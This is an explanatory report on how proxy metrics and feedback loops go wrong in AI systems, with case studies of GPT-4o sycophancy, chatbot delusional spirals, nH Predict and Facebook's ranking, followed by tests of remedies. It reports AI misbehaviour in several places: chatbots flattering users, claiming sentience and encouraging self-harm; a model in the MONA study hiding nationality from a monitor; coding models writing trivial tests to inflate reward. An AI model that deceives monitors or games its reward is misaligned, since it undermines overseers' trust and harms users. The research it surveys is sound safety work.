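A new signal can weaken an old one by taking a share of the total weight. In an invented example, the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.2 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 0.6 points above the candid one. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the weight, the candid reply scores higher overall by 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.12 points. At 30%, the flattering reply scores higher by 0.04 points. The preference reverses at 25%, so a developer who had tried smaller weights without trouble might not expect the reversal.

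OpenAI could have measured how much the thumbs signal contributed by training the same update without it and comparing the two models. Neither explanation includes such a comparison or any figures from the A/B test. The case is still strong evidence that a company can release a sycophantic model because its metrics look good, as experiments on users' preferences and simulations of training on their ratings would suggest. But it involved one update that lasted a few days, so it doesn't show a system drifting over many rounds of retraining.

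OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try new versions early, and revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". The last change would help with users who enjoy flattery at first and tire of it later, but it would do less for someone who remains satisfied for months with a chatbot that always takes their side.

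### Messages from users who came to harm

Some people have reported far worse experiences with chatbots than a few days of flattery. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said they had suffered psychological harm, or whose families said so. One of the 19 died by suicide. Others believed that they had made great scientific discoveries or that a chatbot was conscious and loved them.

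The researchers drew up 28 codes for what a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be sentient. They used the language model Gemini 3 Flash to apply them. On a sample of 560 messages, its coding matched that of the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time.

Chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. The paper puts the share of sycophantic chatbot messages at more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. Both figures use a broad definition of sycophancy that includes summarising what the user has just said, which good counsellors also do.

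Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of them, but encouraged or assisted self-harm after 9.9%. Another 82 messages contained violent thoughts about other people. The paper reports in one passage that chatbots encouraged violence in 33.3% of these cases and in another that they encouraged or facilitated it in 17%. It does not explain the difference.

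Moore and colleagues found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. A company that rewarded its chatbot for engagement, measured by conversation length, might therefore reward romance as well. However, people who are already attached to a chatbot may both declare their love and keep talking, whatever it replies. The researchers present the result as a correlation, and they did not study how any company had trained its chatbot.

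The study cannot estimate how often chatbots harm people, because it includes only people who reported harm. The researchers also left out logs with no sign of delusions, so every log in the study shows some. If 20 people were harmed, they could be 20 out of 100,000 users or 20 out of 100 million, and their logs would look the same.

For the same reason, the sample cannot show that sycophancy raises the risk. In the case of 100,000 users, if 80,000 had a very sycophantic chatbot, the risk of harm was 16 in 80,000 with one and 4 in 20,000 without, which are equal. If only 20,000 had one, the risks were 16 in 20,000 and 4 in 80,000, a sixteenfold difference. A researcher would need the logs of unharmed users to tell these situations apart. Even then, the delusion could be causing the sycophancy, since someone developing a delusion may press a chatbot until it agrees.

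The logs show in detail that such conversations happen, and journalists had independently confirmed some of the events described in them. A follow-up study, *DelusionEval* (2026), used transcripts from 18 such users to build 677 conversation histories and had current chatbots continue them. Using the same histories made it possible to compare chatbots, which the original logs did not allow. The newer chatbots still showed behaviours associated with delusional spirals. The study provides evidence about how chatbots reply once a conversation has gone wrong, but it does not measure how many conversations reach that point.

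### nH Predict and the length of care

OpenAI trained a chatbot to win people's approval. At naviHealth, an American company that manages patients' care after they leave hospital, managers reportedly set staff a target for agreeing with the software that predicted how long patients would need care.

The software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, which can help staff arrange the patient's return home. The insurer UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth in 2020 for more than $1 billion, and says it had begun using nH Predict on 1 July 2019. The dispute concerns its Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that provide public health insurance, mainly to people over 65. The goal is for patients to leave when they are well enough, and the reported metric was how closely the length of their stay matched the estimate.

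The health news outlet STAT, citing internal documents, reported that managers had set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days (summarised in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*). For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, nearly everyone would have to leave on the predicted day. If it applied to the average stay, staff could let one patient stay longer than predicted only by discharging another early.

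Such a target can make the recorded stay match the prediction even when the patient needed longer care. Suppose the software predicts 20 days for three similar patients, who actually need 14, 20 and 26 days. Staff let the first patient leave when ready, because nobody gains from a longer stay, but they end the third patient's care on day 20. Developers then retrain the software to predict the average recorded stay.

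| Stage | Predicted days | Actual days | Average error in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target | 20 | 14, 20, 26 | 4.0 |
| Target introduced | 20 | 14, 20, 20 | 2.0 |
| After one retraining | 18 | 14, 18, 18 | 1.3 |
| After two retrainings | 16.7 | 14, 16.7, 16.7 | 0.9 |

The predictions look more accurate at every stage while the patients who need longer care receive less of it. If this continued, the prediction would approach 14 days, the length of care needed by the patient who recovers fastest, and the error would be almost zero. The harm would appear in other records, such as hospital readmissions or families' bills for private care.

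The retraining in the last two rows is part of the invented example; STAT did not report it. The target alone is enough to halve the error in the second row. Staff in this loop could doubt an estimate and still have a reason to make it come true, whereas the doctors in the radiotherapy example withheld treatment because they believed a prediction.

Families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in November 2023, alleging that the companies used nH Predict to override doctors and deny care that patients needed. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several state-law claims because federal law took precedence. He let the contract claims continue because UnitedHealth had promised in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. He did not decide whether the company had broken that promise.

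UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether it had used nH Predict in place of doctors in the named patients' cases. Becker's reports in *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* that the court refused. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), these include records of how nH Predict works and whether its developers meant it to replace doctors' decisions.

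The order also covers records, going back to November 2017, of performance evaluations, pay and discipline for the staff who recommend how long care should last. These records could confirm or refute STAT's report about the 1% target and show whether staff had such targets before UnitedHealth adopted the software. But the judge excluded the software's data, rules and source code, so the documents may reveal more about the pressure on staff than about whether shortened stays influenced later predictions.

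The same order cites a 2024 Senate investigation in which staff found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The court cited this finding to explain why older documents were relevant. The before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of nH Predict from the effects of other management changes or the pandemic.

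UnitedHealth has said it uses the tool only as a guide. In court it called the claim that nH Predict makes coverage decisions a "faulty premise", and the magistrate judge left that question for later in the case. By August 2026 the two sides were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the families objected that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier.

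The company's reply and STAT's report could both be accurate. A doctor might sign every denial while the employee who recommends an end date has a target tied to the software's estimate. In that case, an estimate meant as guidance would strongly influence how long patients stay, even though a person makes each decision.

### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

Facebook's users commented, liked and shared less during 2017, and its staff feared people might eventually leave. In January 2018 the company changed how it ranked posts in its News Feed. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, announced that the feed would prioritize posts that start conversations and "meaningful interactions between people". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable.

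The stated goal was stronger relationships and greater well-being. The metric was a points system known inside the company as MSI, for "meaningful social interactions". Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* reports the point values for the first half of 2018 from an internal note.

| Interaction with a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
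| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

The system multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people's only connection was a shared group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. Staff chose these values in just over a month. They asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which interactions they found meaningful, and used experiments to estimate whether extra likes or comments led people to post more.

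A comment could count as significant if it contained at least five different words or symbols, so "You should be utterly ashamed" would qualify. Suppose a holiday photo gets 200 likes from friends, worth 200 points at full value, while a provocative article gets 20 likes from strangers, who also argue about it in 30 comments. The article earns 920 points, or 276 after the reduction for strangers, which is still more than the photo earns.

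The metric did part of what the company wanted. Tests in August 2018 indicated that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved daily user numbers. Posts shared by close connections were also more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than posts from distant acquaintances. But *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that many users told the company that summer that the quality of their feeds had declined.

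That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the publisher's most divisive posts were spreading the most. One about race had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". In November an internal Facebook analysis of BuzzFeed and 13 other publishers and websites found that posts with more negative comments received more clicks. Its author warned that some publishers would take advantage of this.

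Political parties described a similar pressure. In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported one Polish party's estimate that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. The system was therefore influencing what people wrote as well as choosing which posts to show. This is the adversarial effect from the theory of metrics, and the Twitter audit could not measure it by comparing two feeds.

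This evidence comes from people who had seen the effect in their own statistics, and the company's researchers took it seriously. But publishers who had lost traffic had a reason to blame Facebook, and parties had a reason to blame it for their own negativity. Wider trends are also hard to interpret. Hagey and Horwitz cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but that period began in autumn 2017, before the ranking changed and during the crisis over Catalan independence. According to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, outside researchers found a shift in engagement with American political groups in late 2018 but said they could not identify the cause without seeing the algorithm.

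Facebook staff proposed several corrections, many of them aimed at resharing. The algorithm boosted posts that it predicted people would keep commenting on or sharing further down a chain of reshares. In tests, reducing this boost for civic and health information appeared to limit the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending it to other subjects, Zuckerberg was open to a test. But according to an internal memo, he would not adopt the change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", so the company was by then judging a correction to the metric's side effects by its impact on the metric.

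Facebook cut the value of the "angry" reaction from 5 points to 1.5 and then, in a change planned for October 2020, to zero. When choosing between zero and 0.5, staff asked the communications team which would be easier to defend in public. In August 2021 Facebook said it would put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

Reducing political content also had side effects. Social Media Today, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that views of news from publishers Facebook considered high-quality fell more than views of less trusted outlets. Complaints about misinformation increased. Engagement may have been helping reliable news too, or the new ranking may have been poorly designed.

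Facebook argued that political divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", since the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares, and that the company had run three tests before the launch. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to limit this. The argument about long-term divisions is a fair reply to those who blame the ranking change for polarisation in general, but it does not address the narrower complaint that the points system rewarded publishers and parties for provoking arguments.

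In 2025 a federal judge rejected the US government's claim that Meta, Facebook's parent company, held a monopoly. In its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Americans now spend only 17% of their time on Facebook viewing content from friends, and much of the rest watching short videos by strangers. This is far from the feed that Facebook announced in 2018, but the judge attributed the shift to several causes, including smartphones and faster mobile data, so it is not evidence that the points system failed.

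On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the public and taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience, and set a penalty of $375 million. WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026) reports that the state's lawyers had criticised algorithms optimised for engagement and time spent. The next day a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google responsible for the depression and anxiety of a woman who had used social media compulsively as a child. It awarded her $6 million, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Meta said it would appeal against both verdicts, and Google said it would appeal against the Los Angeles verdict.

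In August the New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to limit under-18s to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram (MediaPost, *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'*, 2026). The judge found that Meta's platforms had contributed substantially to a mental health crisis among young people but ordered no change to its algorithms, according to a blogger who quotes the order (rawveg, *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars*, 2026). The 2026 cases were about harm to children and did not test whether the 2018 points system had made publishers or political parties more hostile.

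## Tests of remedies: causal measurement, limits on optimisation and monitoring

A remedy has to match the fault. Retraining the care-programme software to predict illness helped because cost had been the wrong target. A new target would not have corrected the college's mistake about tutoring, because that mistake came from confounded records. Researchers have tested most remedies only in simulations, and nearly all of them have drawbacks, such as a lower score or the loss of the speed that made a proxy attractive.

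### Randomising some of the advice

A developer can assign some recommendations at random to avoid crediting an action with results that are due to the kind of people who choose it. The college's tool could recommend tutoring to a random half of its students and omit that recommendation for the rest.

If everyone followed the advice, the pass rate would be 80% with tutors and 70% without. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference needs about 290 students in each group. If the advice changed the behaviour of only half the students, the difference would shrink to 5 points and the trial would need more than four times as many. Effects on graduation are harder to study. Tutoring raises the share of struggling students who graduate from 40% to 45%, and a trial to detect this would need about 1,500 of them in each group and take several years.

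Continuing to randomise a small share of advice also produces records of actions the tool no longer favours. However, some people then receive advice the tool rates as worse. Developers can keep the difference small by randomising only when two options have nearly equal ratings, but they will then learn nothing about cases where the tool wrongly rates one option far above another. A hospital that did this would never discover, for example, that ECMO had begun to save patients whose predicted survival was close to zero.

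Withholding the whole tool from a random group tests whether people do better with it than without it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a working paper by Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), cites a six-year randomised trial of data-driven advising at Georgia State University, which raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. The trial measured graduation, the goal itself, so it shows that advising systems of this kind can work. But it tested the advising protocol as a whole, so it does not show how much the predictions contributed.

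Correct estimates of effects may achieve nothing if nobody uses them. Liu and colleagues also describe a large pilot of a tool for caseworkers who help people find jobs. The tool suggested the employment programme with the best estimated effect for each jobseeker. Researchers randomised which caseworkers could see the suggestions, but those who saw them largely ignored them.

### Predicting long-term effects from early results

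In 2019, the economist Susan Athey and three co-authors proposed the surrogate index, a way to avoid waiting years for each trial. Analysts use past records to learn how several short-term measures together predict the long-term outcome. They then run a short experiment and use its effect on those measures to predict the long-term effect.

Suppose the college's older records show the following for struggling students.

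| First-term result | Share who later complete a degree |
|---|---|
| Passed the ordinary course | 57% |
| Failed the ordinary course | 23% |
| Passed the easier course | 33% |
| Failed the easier course | 13% |

In a one-term experiment, 85% of students on the easier course pass. An index based only on passing, using figures from the ordinary course, would predict that 52% of these students will graduate. Adding the type of course to the index would lower the prediction to 30%, which is the true figure in this example. Without the tool's advice to take the easier course, 40% would have graduated, so the advice is harmful, but it would look beneficial under the first index and harmful only under the second.

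The key assumption, surrogacy, is that the action affects the long-term outcome only through the measures in the index. If tutoring also taught study habits that helped in later years, an index based on first-term results would underestimate its benefit. An index of heartbeats would also have failed in the heart-drug trial, because the drugs caused deaths by another route. The relationship between early and late results must also be the same in the old records as in the new experiment. A tool can change that relationship by changing which students take the easier course.

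Amudala (2026) reports in *PROXIMA* that researchers at Netflix evaluated the index on 200 past A/B tests with 1,098 test arms. Predictions from the first 14 days were consistent with results after 63 days in 95% of cases. Precision for launch decisions was 79%, so about a fifth of the launches the index favoured would have been mistakes, judged by the 63-day results. The test supports the index over two months, much less time than a student needs to finish a degree.

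PROXIMA itself is a method for checking a proxy that a company already uses. It scores the proxy's reliability as

*R* = 0.6 × *C* + 0.2 × *A* + 0.2 × (1 − *F*).

*C* is the correlation between the proxy's effects and the long-term effects across past experiments, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. *A* is the share of experiments in which both effects have the same sign. *F*, the fragility rate, is the share of user groups in which the proxy moved in the opposite direction to the long-term outcome for all users. On this scale, a proxy unrelated to the outcome would typically score about 0.5.

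Amudala tested the method on 80 simulated A/B tests built from two public datasets. In the advertising data, the best proxy scored 0.80, with a fragility rate of 13%. In data from a short-video service, it scored 0.62, with a fragility rate of 68%. Launching whatever raised the proxy led to the right decision in 98.4% of tests on average across the two datasets.

That last figure is weak evidence of the proxy's quality, because the long-term effect was positive in all 50 advertising tests and 29 of the 30 video tests. A company that launched everything without looking at any metric would have done equally well. PROXIMA also chose the same proxy as a simple ranking by correlation.

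Another weakness of the fragility rate is that it compares each group's proxy with the long-term result for everyone. Suppose a change at the college raises graduation overall, but among part-time students it raises the pass rate and lowers graduation. PROXIMA would not flag the part-time students, although the pass rate is misleading for them. It would flag evening students if both their pass rate and graduation fell, even though the pass rate correctly indicated the fall in graduation. Amudala chose this comparison to check whether a group's early results support the decision to launch for everyone. To find groups in which the proxy is misleading, an analyst would need to compare it with each group's own long-term outcome, which takes more data.

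### Penalising departures from the baseline policy

A better index can still fail if a system searches hard enough for actions that score well on it. One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score when the system departs from the baseline policy.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a baseline policy. They call a metric a proxy if it correlates with the goal across the situations and actions that occur under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for the proxy does worse on the goal than the baseline did. This definition excludes metrics that were never related to the goal and systems that improve on the baseline but fall short of the best possible result.

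From this definition they prove a lower limit on how much the goal improves:

improvement in goal ≥ (1/*r*) × [improvement in metric − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)].

Both improvements are in standard deviations under the baseline, and *r* is the correlation. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new mix of situations and actions differs from the baseline mix. Suppose *r* is 0.8 and the metric improves by 0.4. If χ² is 0.25, the goal must improve by at least 0.125. If χ² is 1, the lower bound is −0.25, so the goal may have got worse. If the new mix includes an action that never occurs under the baseline, χ² is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

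The KL penalty that chatbot developers already use compares the system's choices in each situation with the baseline's. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this can miss harm that builds up over time. In their diabetes simulation, a system controls a patient's insulin using a metric that prioritises saving money on insulin. Giving slightly less than usual at each step keeps every choice close to the baseline, but the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalise the system for differences from the baseline in the situations it brings about, as well as in its actions.

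They also tested both penalties in two other simulations. In one, self-driving cars in mixed traffic are meant to shorten everyone's journey, but their metric is average speed. Without a penalty, they block the slip road onto a motorway, so traffic already on the motorway moves freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely. In the other, a system sets lockdown rules during a pandemic, and the metric leaves out the political damage some decisions cause. The table gives the median score on the true goal, and scores closer to zero are better.

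| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Metric with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true goal | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the disasters in the second row. The new penalty achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over the baseline in traffic and glucose control, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. Most of its advantage in glucose control came from counting situations, since a KL penalty that counted situations scored −48.9, while a χ² penalty on actions alone scored −74.8. In a chatbot test, where counting situations is equivalent to counting actions, χ² did slightly better than KL.

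These results are for the best strength of each penalty, which the researchers chose by looking at the true goal. A developer who sees only the metric cannot do that. The theory suggests a strength based on the correlation *r*, which the developer could estimate by measuring the goal in a sample of baseline cases. The new penalty also worked over a wider range of strengths than the usual one, so the exact choice may matter less.

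A penalty of this kind preserves any faults in the baseline. It would have discouraged the hospital in the radiotherapy example from withdrawing an effective treatment, but it would equally discourage a hospital from withdrawing an ineffective one. If developers reset the baseline to the latest version after every retraining, small permitted changes can add up to a large one. The penalty used in regularised retraining instead shrinks predictions towards zero and does not restrict the choice of actions.

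### Removing the reward for influencing people

A penalty discourages all unusual behaviour, including useful innovations. Researchers have also tried to remove only the incentive to influence people or records. One approach, short-horizon training, trains a system on the immediate results of each action, so that it gains nothing from influence that pays off later. The polarising recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation gave up clicks early in a session to gain more afterwards, and short-horizon training would remove that incentive.

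However, a system trained this way has no incentive to plan. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, therefore adds a second reward, for which an overseer must judge how useful an action will be later without seeing what it leads to. The system can then learn long plans, but only ones whose steps make sense to the overseer.

In one test, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always indicated the right decision and cash flow did only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing.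 The model trained with MONA scored about as high as a model could without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

A coding experiment gave a similar result. Models wrote test cases for a program and then the program itself, and ordinary training taught them to write trivial tests. Models trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward, but their programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

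The method stopped working when Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of a simulated loan decision, and the model soon learned to hide nationality again. This limits how developers can combine remedies. Outcomes are the best protection against mistaken credit, but rewarding each step by its outcome restores the incentive that MONA removes. Developers could still use outcomes to evaluate a finished model. However, if they reject versions until one passes, they are also selecting on outcomes, much like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

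MONA also does nothing about harmful behaviour that is rewarded within a single step, such as sycophancy, an example its developers give. They do not recommend MONA for today's systems because it rules out good strategies that an overseer would not recognise, and the risk it addresses is still limited.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a more selective way to remove the incentive. The designer first chooses a "delicate" part of the world, such as users' political views, that the system should not use to achieve its goals. The designer then trains the system by scoring each action as if that part had developed as it would have under some default behaviour. The system still gets credit for later benefits that do not come from changing that part.

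The following invented figures give the change in a recommender's expected clicks from showing one post.

| Post | Ordinary training | Immediate clicks only | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provocation: loses 0.3 clicks now, gains 0.4 later by hardening the user's politics | +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Useful article: loses 0.1 now, gains 0.3 later because a satisfied user returns | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

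Both remedies stop the system from recommending the provocation, but only the path-specific objective lets it still recommend the useful article. Unlike the penalty on preference shifts that Carroll and colleagues tested, the path-specific objective does not penalise the system when good recommendations lead a user to love opera, although it gives no credit for the extra clicks that the new taste brings.

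Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tried this in the news simulation that Krueger and colleagues had built. Readers' interests changed more slowly than with ordinary training, accuracy was about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping slowed the change at first but increased it in the end. Interests still drifted under every method. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because the simulated readers grow to like whatever they see.

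Removing a system's incentive to change people's views therefore protects them only if its accidental influence is mostly harmless. If the articles a reader finds most interesting also happen to be radicalising, the system will still recommend them. The method also requires an estimate of how people's preferences would have developed without the system. Experiments alone cannot provide that estimate beyond a single step, so designers have to rely on a simulation or further assumptions.

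### Monitoring a tool whose warnings change treatment

None of these training methods guarantees that a tool will help patients, so hospitals also need to monitor it in use. As the blood-pressure example showed, a successful warning can look like a false alarm. A hospital could measure the tool's real accuracy by hiding its warnings for a random group of patients and recording how many develop low blood pressure.

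In that example, patients who trigger a warning have a 40% risk without treatment and a 20% risk with it. To estimate the 40% to within about 10 percentage points, the hospital would have to hide roughly 90 warnings, and about 18 more patients would have an episode as a result. It would have to repeat this to find out whether accuracy was changing. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, a preprint by Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), argues that hiding warnings becomes hard to justify once clinicians rely on a tool and it is part of standard care.

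The preprint proposes estimating what would have happened without the tool. The first step is to work out how much the tool has changed the outcome through treatment:

effect of tool = (effect of treatment × share treated) after introduction − (effect of treatment × share treated) before.

Suppose nobody in the blood-pressure example received early treatment before the hospital introduced the tool. Afterwards, half of the 200 patients trigger a warning and receive it, which lowers their risk by 20 points. The effect of the tool is −0.20 × 0.5, or −10 points across all patients. The second step corrects the share of warnings that were right:

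corrected share = observed share − (effect of tool ÷ share of patients with a warning).

In the records, 20% of patients with a warning had an episode. The corrected figure is 0.20 + 0.10/0.5, or 40%, which is the true risk without treatment. A similar correction raises sensitivity, the share of episodes the tool would have predicted, from 67% to 80%.

The same calculation can show that a tool is harmful. Before the radiotherapy model was introduced, every patient received a treatment that lowered the death rate by 10 points on average. Afterwards, only patients with slow-growing tumours received it, and it had no effect on their survival. The model therefore caused 0 − (−10) = 10 more deaths per 100 patients, even though its AUC had risen.

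All of this depends on knowing the effect of treatment. If the hospital thought early treatment lowered the risk of low blood pressure by only 10 points, the corrected share would be 30%, and the hospital might wrongly conclude that the tool had deteriorated. Confounding makes such errors likely. In the radiotherapy example, the hospital had treated everyone, so it could not learn the treatment's effect from its own records. It would have needed outside evidence, such as a randomised trial.

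Ansari and colleagues tested the method in simulations of four situations, including one in which another new test also prompted treatment. When the tool raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed share of correct warnings was off by about 65% and the observed sensitivity by about 40%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values throughout. The method covers tools that make one prediction per patient about a yes-or-no outcome and influence clinicians only through alerts. It does not cover a risk score that updates every hour.

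### Trials for tools that keep changing

*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between monitoring a tool's technical performance, monitoring patients' health, and running trials to find out whether the tool changed patients' health. A tool can stay accurate but stop helping patients, for example because clinicians stop acting on its alerts. Patients' health can also change for reasons unrelated to the tool. The review proposes rules for deciding when a warning sign from monitoring should lead to a formal trial.

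It also argues that conventional randomised trials are poorly suited to clinical AI, because they take years and test a version that may be obsolete by the end. The definition of the outcome can also change. International guidelines redefined sepsis in 2016, and models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one. Fosset and colleagues recommend learning from pragmatic trials, which take place in routine care, and adaptive platform trials, which can add or drop treatments under one protocol.

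The objection about obsolete versions is weaker if the trial tests a policy of updating the tool instead of a single version. Researchers could randomly assign some hospitals to use a tool and retrain it every quarter, and others to go without it. The result would include the effects of the updates and of any feedback loop they caused, which most existing trials cannot measure. The trial would be expensive because it would need many hospitals and separate records for each group. It also would not identify which update had caused a problem.

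### Whether a human decision-maker is enough

UnitedHealth says it uses nH Predict only as a guide, which implies that the people making the decisions can correct its mistakes. People do sometimes correct software, but their judgement does not always improve on it. The participants in Kovach and colleagues' experiment would have done better by copying the software's answers. A doctor who can examine the patient has a better chance of correcting the software than a participant who has only the same photograph to go on.

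In the care programme, doctors' choices barely changed the share of Black patients who enrolled. Fosset and colleagues warn of automation bias, in which clinicians accept a wrong prediction because a machine produced it. People can also reject a correct prediction, as the caseworkers who ignored their tool may have done, and too many warnings can make this more likely. Liu and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the widely used Epic Sepsis Model produced alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

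Even careful reviewers see one case at a time. If a tool stops suggesting referral for a group of patients, each decision may look reasonable to the doctor who makes it, and the pattern will appear only in pooled records. Reviewers also need to be free to disagree with the software, which is difficult if managers judge them by how closely they follow it, as STAT reported happened at naviHealth.

With feeds and chatbots, the decision-maker is also the person the system influences. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments gave higher ratings to replies that made them less willing to apologise, so their judgement would not have protected them. Human oversight is useful in some settings, but an organisation that relies on it should test it, for example by adding known errors to practice cases and counting how many its staff catch.

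### Narrower systems or richer metrics

In a newspaper column, *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) blames recent AI failures on training general-purpose models to score well on one narrow measure after another, such as user approval or task completion. He suspects that each round of training adds a skill but distorts the model's behaviour elsewhere, though he says it is impossible to know for sure. He recommends that companies use simpler metrics, which he thinks are harder to game, and build applications that each do one kind of work.

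Some of the evidence on decision support fits his argument. Facebook's points system combined several kinds of interaction, yet publishers found that it rewarded provocative content. OpenAI used several reward signals in its GPT-4o update and could not say exactly how much each had contributed to the model's flattery. A simpler metric might have made both problems easier to diagnose.

But narrow systems with simple metrics have failed too. The care-programme software did one job and predicted one number. Sahoo and Shenk's legal model worked in a single field, with a formula anyone could read, and its accuracy fell sharply. Acemoglu claims that a model used only for legal work should not cause broader problems. That may be true, but its clients would still get bad legal advice.

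Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem supports the opposite conclusion, because whatever a metric omits can fall to its lowest level. Fosset and colleagues likewise want hospitals to prioritise patients' outcomes, fairness and workflow over narrow measures of performance. Adding components to a metric helps only if they capture something the goal requires. At the college, counting required courses as well as passes would have exposed the problem with the easier course, but counting logins to the advising tool would not have.

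The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns what a system may do and the other concerns what its owners measure. The college could limit its tool to recommending courses that count towards a student's degree, train it on a simple metric, and keep checking graduation, tutoring and students' later results. But if the college repeatedly used those checks to choose between versions of the tool, the checks would become targets too.

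### The European duty to deal with feedback loops

The European Union's AI Act regulates feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into use. Under Article 15, developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs, and must address any such loops with suitable measures.

The duty is not yet in force. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including some in education and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

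The article leaves the choice of remedy to developers. It covers only part of the problem, because it concerns biased outputs in systems that keep learning. It is unclear whether it would cover a college that refits its tool by hand each term. A fixed score with a poor target, such as the five-year limit in the liver scheme, would fall outside this duty because it does not learn from use.
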